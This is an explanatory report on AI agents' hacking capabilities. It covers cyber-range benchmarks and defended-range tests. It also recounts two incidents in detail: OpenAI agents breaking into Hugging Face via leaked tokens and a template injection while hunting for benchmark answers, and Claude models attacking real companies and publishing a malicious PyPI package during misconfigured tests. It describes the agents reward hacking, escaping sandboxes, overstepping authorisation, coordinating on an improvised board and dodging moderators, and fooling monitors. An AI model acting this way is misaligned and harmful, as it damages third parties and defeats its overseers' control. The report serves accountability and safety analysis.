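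One failure also doesn't normally end a run. If an agent got a step right only 60% of the time but could try each step four times, it would fail a step only when all four tries failed, which would happen 2.6% of the time. It would then complete all 32 steps in about 44% of runs. With one try per step, it would complete them in less than one in ten million runs. Alternative routes help for the same reason, since an agent that can't get into one machine may find a password for the next one somewhere else.

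The attempts aren't independent, because an agent that has misunderstood how a system works may well make the same mistake four times. GLM-5.2, for instance, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a stall doesn't show whether the model lacked a particular skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. Success can also carry over, because one stolen administrator password may make the next several steps easy.

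Agents can retry failed actions without penalty on The Last Ones only because no defenders are monitoring it. Suppose, for illustration, that each action had a 2% chance of leading a defender to disconnect the agent. An agent that needed one action per step would get through 32 steps without being disconnected about half the time. If it needed four actions per step, its chance would fall to about 8%. The ability to recover from mistakes, which helps an agent so much on an undefended range, would be much less useful on a network with even mediocre monitoring.

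### Getting in and getting further

One planted route on one network might suit some models by chance. To avoid this, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Peking University, had AI agents build many networks. *RangeFactory* describes the resulting benchmark, RangeBench, which contains 1,148 test networks with 287 different chains of attack. Each chain appears in four networks that differ in the number and type of other machines around it.

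Every chain has three vulnerable machines, one in each layer of a company network. The attacker has to break into the first from outside, use it to reach the second, and use the second to reach the third. The flaws in a chain therefore have to work together. A flaw that only lets an intruder read files is no use if the next attack requires running commands, and a firewall between two machines can block an attack that worked on a single machine. The researchers first attacked each flawed program to find out what it let an intruder do, then combined only the compatible ones.

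The researchers then gave an agent notes on each flaw and had it attack the finished networks from start to finish. It succeeded on 1,148 of 1,840, and they discarded the rest. A check of 150 of the remaining networks found that the flaws still worked as intended in 146. Discarding the networks the agent failed to beat ensures that every remaining one can be beaten, but it also removes attack chains that were too difficult for the agent, so the benchmark may be easier than a random sample of real networks.

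Even so, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got into the first machine failed to complete the attack, so initial access is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. If the two remaining machines were equally difficult, the agents would have succeeded at each about 73% to 87% of the time. That is lower than the 96% per step on The Last Ones, but breaking into another machine can take many of AISI's smaller steps.

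An earlier experiment gives some idea of why agents get stuck. In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on a network of 46 machines from a Singapore Armed Forces defence exercise. Unlike AISI's agents, these started outside the network. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each had three runs of 2 to 5.5 hours. Both found machines and possible flaws, but one never got in. The other got in every time but never reached a second machine.

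The agents made poor decisions, but they didn't lose track of what they were doing, as older models often had. One ruled out an attack because the version number looked wrong, when a human tester would have tried it. The other kept losing its connection to the machine it had broken into, and each time it broke in again and carried on exploring without first making the connection stable. Faults in the test network cut the runs short, and Sonnet 4.5 is now well behind the best models, so the experiment is better evidence about how agents fail than about how often they fail today.

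An expert's plan can make up for some of an agent's weaknesses, but it isn't enough if the agent can't carry it out reliably. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave agents a foothold in a Windows network and two attacks to carry out, one with nine tasks and the other with ten. Agents completed more tasks when they followed an expert's plan than when they made their own, but they often failed either way. Many failures involved mishandled credentials or badly formed commands. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *CyScenarioBench*, where models that do well on separate tasks often fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors.

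### Adding defenders

AISI said in April 2026 that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring, where people or programs respond to attacks as they happen. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, also argues that tests need active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, using other AI agents as the defenders.

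They first ran an attacking agent on undefended networks. It captured 52% of the flags on a commercial practice network of 15 machines, and 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight networks from an open-source collection called MHBench. On professional exercises for military and business clients, with more than 20 machines, it took full control every time. The agent had only an hour on each MHBench network and no fixed time limit on the others, so the professional exercises weren't necessarily easier.

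The researchers then added defenders, which could change settings, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. They tried one defender at a bottleneck in the network, one on every machine, and a single defender with administrator rights over all the machines.

| Network | Attacker's result without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | all flags | no flags |
| MHBench, 30 machines | all flags | no flags |
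| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | no machines |
| Company exercise, 13 machines | 11 machines | about 6 machines, with progress three times slower |

The MHBench results are for the most effective defensive arrangement. Even so, the drop is large, and part of it probably comes from ordinary maintenance. The defenders on MHBench spent their first few minutes securing the machines, which can close a planted route before the attacker gets far along it. They could also change whatever they liked without interrupting any employee's work, which a real company's security team can rarely do. Some of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the professional exercises, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

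Detecting the attacker was not enough to protect the network. In the company exercise, the researchers also tried a smaller model, alias2-mini, as the defender. It detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it failed to replace the credentials, so an intruder with a working password could still log in, and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

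AI agents may be improving faster at crossing networks than at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve evading defences, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular still considers Astra a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Most published scores come from undefended ranges, so they probably measure the part of an intrusion in which agents have improved most.

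### A live university network

Researchers have also compared an agent with people on a real network. ARTEMIS, a Stanford University system in which several agents work together, took part in a penetration test, an attack that the owner authorises to find weaknesses. According to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it outperformed nine of the ten human participants on a university network with 8,000 machines.

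Nobody had planted a route through that network, so one of the main objections to cyber ranges does not apply to this result. The result is weaker evidence on whether an agent could take over an organisation in secret, because penetration testers usually get credit for finding and reporting weaknesses, and can do well without stealing anything or staying hidden for long.

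## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Unlike the university that ARTEMIS attacked, Hugging Face had not agreed to a test when AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's. The most detailed account is the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face also reconstructed the attack from its own side. Breached.Company, a news site, compared these accounts with two others, one of them by outside investigators, and found that they agree on the forensic evidence.

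### An attempt to cheat on a test

OpenAI was measuring its models' capabilities with ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They inferred that the company might host the benchmark's data and solutions, and went looking for them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the answers. The agents escaped their isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in one of OpenAI's internal services.

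The hardest tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Agents that could work longer on a task were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow.

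Training had probably made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI calls it "reward hacking", which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded for a correct answer. OpenAI found that this general kind of cheating became more frequent during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

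Some agents questioned whether they had permission, but they carried on. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, one wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized", then added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution."

### Tokens that users had already exposed

The agents first used credentials that Hugging Face's users had leaked. On 10 July one agent found 14 of them in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that they allowed changes to the users' files and posted them on the message board for the other agents. The agent got this access by searching and using what it found, without exploiting a software flaw or deceiving anyone.

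The leaked tokens gave the agents only the rights of ordinary users, such as uploading a dataset. A human attacker could have gained the same rights by signing up for a Hugging Face account, which members of the public can do. Signing up might have been harder for an agent without an email address, so the tokens may have mattered more to the agents than they would have to a person.

OpenAI's agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. On 13 May an agent that needed a missing file for a training task used a publicly exposed token to search for it on Hugging Face. On 26 May other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository, a place for storing files or code. One of these agents then set up a small web application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack, but using the tokens without their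 owners' permission was still unauthorised access.

The missing safeguard was the same in both months. Someone had to notice the exposed tokens and withdraw them before an agent tried them.

### Flaws in the processing of datasets

The agents needed software flaws to get from a user's account into Hugging Face's own systems. The company automatically processes datasets that users upload, so strangers' files routinely reach its production systems, which run the live service. On 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset designed to attack the machines that do this processing, called workers.

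IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the two main flaws that Hugging Face identified. The first exposed a worker's local files, including credentials. The second was a template injection, which let the agents run commands on a worker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written within days of the attack, had also named a template injection, but described the other flaw as a loader that ran code from outside.

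The flaw that let the agents read files gave them secrets, which they could use only where those secrets worked. The flaw that let them run commands gave them a foothold inside the network. OpenAI also describes a memory error that let an agent read a small piece of a worker's memory, but the agents took over workers through the template injection.

Breaking into Hugging Face was harder in one respect than the benchmark the agents were supposed to be solving, because they had to find the flaws themselves. But the agents solved their problem by attacking Hugging Face because it was an easier target overall, since a template injection doesn't require an attacker to defeat memory protections.

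Strict handling of uploaded files would have stopped this part of the attack. A dataset should be able to supply values but not determine which local files a worker reads or what commands it runs. Hugging Face says it has since closed the paths that let datasets run code.

### From one worker to administrator

After the agents had taken over a worker, they again relied mostly on credentials. These were service credentials, which programs use to log in to one another, and they gave far more access than a user's token. Shortly before midnight on 11 July, an agent used one to obtain a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of machines that run as a single system). The secret allowed the agent to list about 54 destinations and to view one cluster with rights equivalent to an administrator's.

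By early the next day, the agents could change the infrastructure as well as look at it. They had gone from running code on a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that one shared credential carried full administrator rights. As with the furniture wholesaler's reused password, but on a much larger scale, one stolen secret opened systems that had no need to share it.

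Narrower permissions limited another part of the same intrusion. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, repeated the template injection on a different worker and collected that machine's temporary credentials. The agent could use them to read information about the machine itself, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for broader lists and secrets.

The agents that got further collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, staff messaging platform and virtual private network (VPN), which admits approved machines to a protected network. The VPN credentials helped them get around the network's protection for private code. They also obtained a signing key, the secret a system uses to mark its tokens as genuine, and used it to forge a token that let them download a private file from a user's account. No password rule or second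 login step would have protected that user, because the system accepted the forged token as proof that the user had already logged in.

Neither company describes the agents deceiving an employee to get in. The agents alternated between the other two broad methods, using credentials and exploiting software flaws. Leaked user tokens gave them the rights to upload, flaws let them turn an upload into control of a worker, and service credentials let them extend that control to the clusters.

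### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Some took place outside its systems. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as explaining that it rebuilt the sequence from logs on an outside code sandbox, and that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

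Fortune (2026), reporting Hugging Face's findings in July, notes that most of the actions failed. Their number is therefore better evidence of the agents' persistence than of the damage they did. A human intruder might have given up or avoided making so many easily detected attempts. The agents could keep replacing failed approaches with new ones, and they needed only a few to work.

Those few gave the agents a great deal of access. They ran code on 41 production workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. According to IBTimes UK, the only customer content Hugging Face found they had accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, the older benchmark of software flaws. This fits the explanation that they were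 looking for answers.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and its published software packages were clean. Other developers download and run what the company hosts, so a hidden change could have turned the break-in into a supply-chain attack on many of them.

The agents came close to the software supply chain. On 13 July they used a stolen key to change a private code repository, propose a draft revision and start the company's automatic checks on it, but the draft never became part of a release. According to Fortune, every destructive request they sent to the cloud systems used a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out. The damage was therefore limited partly because of what the agents were trying to do, and someone who wanted to sabotage the company would not have had the same reason to hold back.

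### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate signs of an attack from harmless activity in its security records. Several suspicious signals together revealed the break-in. The agents had entered the production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of its timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

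This was quick compared with Mandiant's median of 14 days. But the agents gained administrator-level access in less than a day, so a response on Monday came too late to contain them. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The company also used AI agents to investigate more than 17,000 events in the attackers' records. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company.

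The refusal shows a weakness in relying on filters to keep attackers out. The filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder, and the agents that carried out the attack ran without such filters. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but it did not argue for removing filters from commercial models.

### Why OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July

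When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The first useful clue came from a separate attack inside OpenAI. On 19 July a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI's investigators at first saw no link to the Hugging Face break-in, and the company says this activity did not contribute to it.

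On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

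OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw that an agent was using the improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity in the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents working on ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

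A much clearer sign came on 5 July, when investigators found, after heavy use by the agents had made the internal service unavailable, that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw they had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the service as rebuilt.

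OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. The leaders handling incidents did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages to one another, and staff had treated the June alarm as a side effect of a test. That explanation was dangerous to accept, because an agent with permission to attack a test machine sets off much the same alarms as one attacking something else. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the company had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

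### The models and their missing safeguards

Two models took part, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. Its agents carried out the main attack chain, from the first upload to the clusters. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part, confirming that leaked user credentials worked, repeating the attack on a worker and copying some private data.

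OpenAI had removed or reduced the protections that its customers' agents normally have. The models ran without cyber classifiers, the usual instructions to stay within permitted limits, or a second model to check risky actions before they happened. In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and software it uses in its public products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. The second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run OpenAI tested.

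Those results are encouraging for ordinary customers, though they come from OpenAI itself. They are less reassuring about a criminal who controls an open-weight model, because the criminal can leave out the instructions and the second model. They are also better evidence of whether an agent will attempt an attack than of whether it can succeed.

Sharing discoveries made the agents more effective than one agent would have been. After one found a way to read a worker's files, others used the same method and passed on the credentials they obtained. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of finding a particular way in. Among 300 agents working independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 95%. If that agent posts the method where the others can read it, all 300 can use it. Real agents built on the same model would make some of the same mistakes, so the advantage would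 be smaller, but a defender would still have to withstand the best attempt.

OpenAI's staff did much to create these conditions by choosing the test, switching off safeguards and letting the agents keep working. People had almost no part in directing the intrusion, since the agents chose Hugging Face as a target and worked out how to enter it. Later arguments about what the incident proves depend partly on which of these facts people consider more important.

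### Accounts and machines at other companies

The agents also used systems that had nothing to do with the test, including those of a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1". By 9 July they had a credential that one of the company's users had exposed in public. As with the leaked Hugging Face tokens, they used it to log in as someone else, and they stored stolen credentials and attack files in that person's account until 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence that they had affected the company's data or systems in any other way.

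A customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing, had put an application for the CyberGym benchmark on the internet without a login check. An agent took full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the application ran, and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the open connection allowed anyone on the internet to run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026).

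Modal says that its own platform remained secure, and OpenAI agrees. The agent broke into one customer's environment but not into Modal or other customers' environments. A login check on the benchmark application would probably have kept the agent out. Even a benchmark application is worth protecting, because an intruder can use its internet connection to launch attacks that appear to come from its owner.

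### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

The attack led OpenAI to search about 50 petabytes of records for other unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI described some of the cases as unintended use of the internet, and the Hugging Face attack remained the most severe incident it had identified, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

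In one incident, agents had been writing messages to one another on a German wiki. Researchers found that when the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround for the others (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it needed standards for deciding when to disclose such events. It had previously treated misbehaviour by its models largely as a research matter.

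ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, brought on 16 November 2026, includes incidents involving Australian government websites, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and RubyGems (a public collection of software packages).

California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK writes that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. These figures don't count the same things as the notices, since one incident can affect several organisations, and an agent can escape a test without breaking into anyone else's systems. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also complains that the company refused to give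 investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. The state's allegations remain unproven, and OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found.

California's lawsuit also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, an agent left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If that account is correct, the company had become much better at noticing its agents' behaviour but still lacked a reliable way to stop them at once.

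Outside researchers have seen only part of what happened. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack on terms set by OpenAI. Fortune reports that their review covered roughly one week and left out the separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, deeper access to its models and internal systems. METR will assess, among other things, how OpenAI monitors its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

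## Claude models enter real organisations during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations since April. In August it discovered a fourth case, from January. Claude's test machines had been left connected to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had used unknown flaws to get out of their test environment.

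### The exercises and the open connection

All four cases began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described a simulation and told Claude it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the data. Irregular built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the machines connected to the internet.

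Such exercises often include realistic companies and websites, so a real website would not have looked obviously out of place. The models ran without cyber classifiers or the usual monitoring, although they had received their normal safety training. People set the exercises and told Claude to attack, but nobody chose the real targets or approved the steps. In September Anthropic reported that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

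### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had got into a real organisation's systems.

The total includes every run with a possible connection, and agents tried to attack real systems in few of those runs, so this figure is not a success rate. Calculating one would require the number of runs in which an agent attacked a real system, including the failures, and Anthropic reported only the successes. The figure does suggest that agents rarely ended up in real companies' systems during these tests, but it can't show how often they would get in if someone told them to.

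The first search also missed a set of records, and Anthropic found the January case among them while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records, many from tests and training that had nothing to do with hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe.

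### A company with the wrong name

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a particular user. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model used tools about 1,800 times without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name.

Within about 45 actions of discovering the real company, the agent had downloaded the email addresses of all users of the company's application. It then read users' chat histories and deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. In three other runs of the exercise, an agent attacked the same company. Across the four runs, the agents took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic called this the most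 serious damage it had found.

The real company seems to have been easier to break into than the fictional one, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the agent also had trouble reaching its intended target. Being real doesn't make a company's website harder to attack, and designers of hacking exercises usually remove the easiest ways in.

### A malicious package and a missing phone number

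In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public collection from which most developers install Python software. If the company's machines installed the package, its hidden code would send back their credentials. This supply-chain attack would also reach anyone else who installed the package.

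Opening a PyPI account was the hardest part. PyPI required an email address, and the agent needed a phone number to get one. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried to get money to pay for one by using credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, but it eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It published the package more than 1,300 actions after choosing the plan.

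A person with a mobile phone could have opened the account in a few minutes. Agents lack many ordinary things that websites expect users to have, so a phone number check can hold up an agent that is capable of writing malicious software. But the check only delayed this agent, because it could keep trying email services until it found one that let it sign up. A criminal directing an agent could also supply the phone number.

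PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which exposed its own credentials, and the agent used them to enter the company's live database. The company had to run strangers' code to check it for malware, but it could have kept valid credentials out of that code's reach. The agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

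In July, Anthropic reported only that one of the 15 systems was a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The count of 15 is therefore poor evidence of how far the package would have spread among ordinary developers, who had no reason to install something with that name.

### Two agents that lost their targets

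An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was making normal progress on its exercise when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model looked for the machine elsewhere and scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet. It assumed some of the machines it found were targets meant for other competitors. It tried to enter several and got into one, a real company's application. There it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the system remotely.

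One success from 9,000 targets understates how well the agent's attacks worked, because a scan only checks what is there and the agent made a serious attempt on just a few targets. An intruder who doesn't care which company it breaks into can succeed even if very few of its attempts work. Such an intruder is much more dangerous to the furniture wholesaler than to a bank, since a wide scan finds whoever has left something open.

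In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The agent recognised that the exercise was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in the test software prevented this. Seven later attempts also failed. The agent then found and gained access to a machine belonging to an outside organisation.

The agent found a password in a file on the machine and used it to become administrator. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. It stopped when it used up its token allowance.

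### Basic weaknesses were enough

These intrusions required none of the skills that ExploitGym measures. Anthropic says Claude used weak passwords and parts of applications that required no login, and found no complex vulnerabilities. The research model used SQL injection and read credentials from a debug page, which shows programmers what a program is doing and should never be open to the public.

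Login checks and the standard fix for SQL injection would have removed several of these weaknesses. Turning off the debug page before the application went live would have kept its credentials private. In the January case, the owner could have kept the password out of a readable file.

The incidents also weaken the argument that agents do well in tests only because researchers have planted a solution. Nobody had planted a route into these companies, and several of the agents had just spent hours on a planted target without success. But the incidents came to light because the agents got in, so they show that some real organisations are easy for an agent to enter, but not how common such organisations are.

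The intrusions mostly went unnoticed. By its July announcement, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected anything. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names that might be used in a hacking exercise, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. Anthropic itself took about seven months to find the January intrusion in its own records.

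### What the models did when a target looked real

The agents reacted differently to signs that they had left the exercise. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was simulated. Part of its argument was that the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took to be made up. The research model stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

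To find out what had made the difference, Anthropic changed what the models had just seen at points in the original records and restarted them from there. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted against the real company at all, and how often it did something more intrusive than reading pages or data.

| Information added to the record | Any action against the company | Scanning, changing data or trying to bypass a login |
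|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| Evidence that the company had existed for years | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction to the agent forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that it was real. The model had assumed it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

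Mythos 5 is the more worrying case. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from its run separately, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of replies admitting that it might be from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence.

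Mythos 5 refrained from publishing the package by its original route only when told outright that it was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of attempts. The model stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder of the exercise's limits, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

The research model may have stopped by luck. When researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same line of reasoning kept leading it to continue, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

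The same model behaved much better when it was told that it could abandon a broken exercise without penalty. It gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up without being told that it could. Both results suggest that having an impossible task and no way to quit made the intrusions considerably more likely.

These experiments have weaknesses. Restarting a model partway through an attack may encourage it to continue, and Anthropic relied heavily on other AI models to classify the answers. The wording of a question could also change the answer. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when researchers described its reply as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. A model's written reasoning is evidence of why it acted, but it can be incomplete or wrong.

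Newer models behave better, but not well enough to rule out a repeat. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the exercise actively pushed the models towards bad behaviour, which probably raised all three figures. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that the setting was fake.

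### Was it an operational failure?

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). The case for this view is that Claude was told to attack and was falsely told that it could not reach anything outside the exercise, and that a properly closed network would have prevented all the intrusions.

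Anthropic had largely abandoned this explanation within six weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the tests had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, but also blamed the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

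Outside commentators disagree about what is mainly to blame. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the safety-testing supply chain more than the individual models. The Next Web had earlier reported breaches at three AI companies that were linked to one outside supplier, and the article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. When several developers buy tests from the same firm, a mistake by that firm can expose outsiders to all of those developers' models.

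Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, puts more weight on the model's behaviour. He told CBS News (*Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*) that the fourth incident involved a model "fundamentally confused about what is happening" while it hacked into systems. He thought newer models were less likely to have this particular problem. The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, quoted by SC Media, focuses on the developer's responsibility, arguing that prosecutors have to investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and that AI companies which use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire".

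The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control. It describes models breaking through boundaries and acting against real systems without specific authorisation. Acting without authorisation fits Claude's behaviour in these tests better than breaking through boundaries does, because Claude used a connection that was already open.

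Both explanations can be true, since the open connection made the intrusions possible and the models' readiness to continue made them worse. The dispute matters less to the question of whether an agent can break in, because a criminal would deliberately connect the agent to the internet and tell it that it was allowed to attack the target.

Cyber classifiers would hinder such a criminal more than the model's own doubts would. When Anthropic ran the classifiers used with its released models on the records of the first three incidents, they flagged each one almost immediately, mainly because the instructions described an attack. They still flagged more than 40% of the turns when given only the agents' actions, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

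Other checks were less reliable. A program that approves or refuses each action in Anthropic's coding tool would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise. An AI monitor that reviews records afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when researchers hid that reasoning. With the reasoning visible, the monitor had also accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

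Anthropic has since asked outside testers to check before each test that the network is closed, and to make sure the exercise can be solved. It also wants prompts to forbid internet access rather than state that there is none, because that statement may be false. A monitor must also be able to stop a run in progress.

METR agreed in September to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's records and staff. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. For now, nearly all the evidence about why the models acted as they did comes from Anthropic, which trained them.

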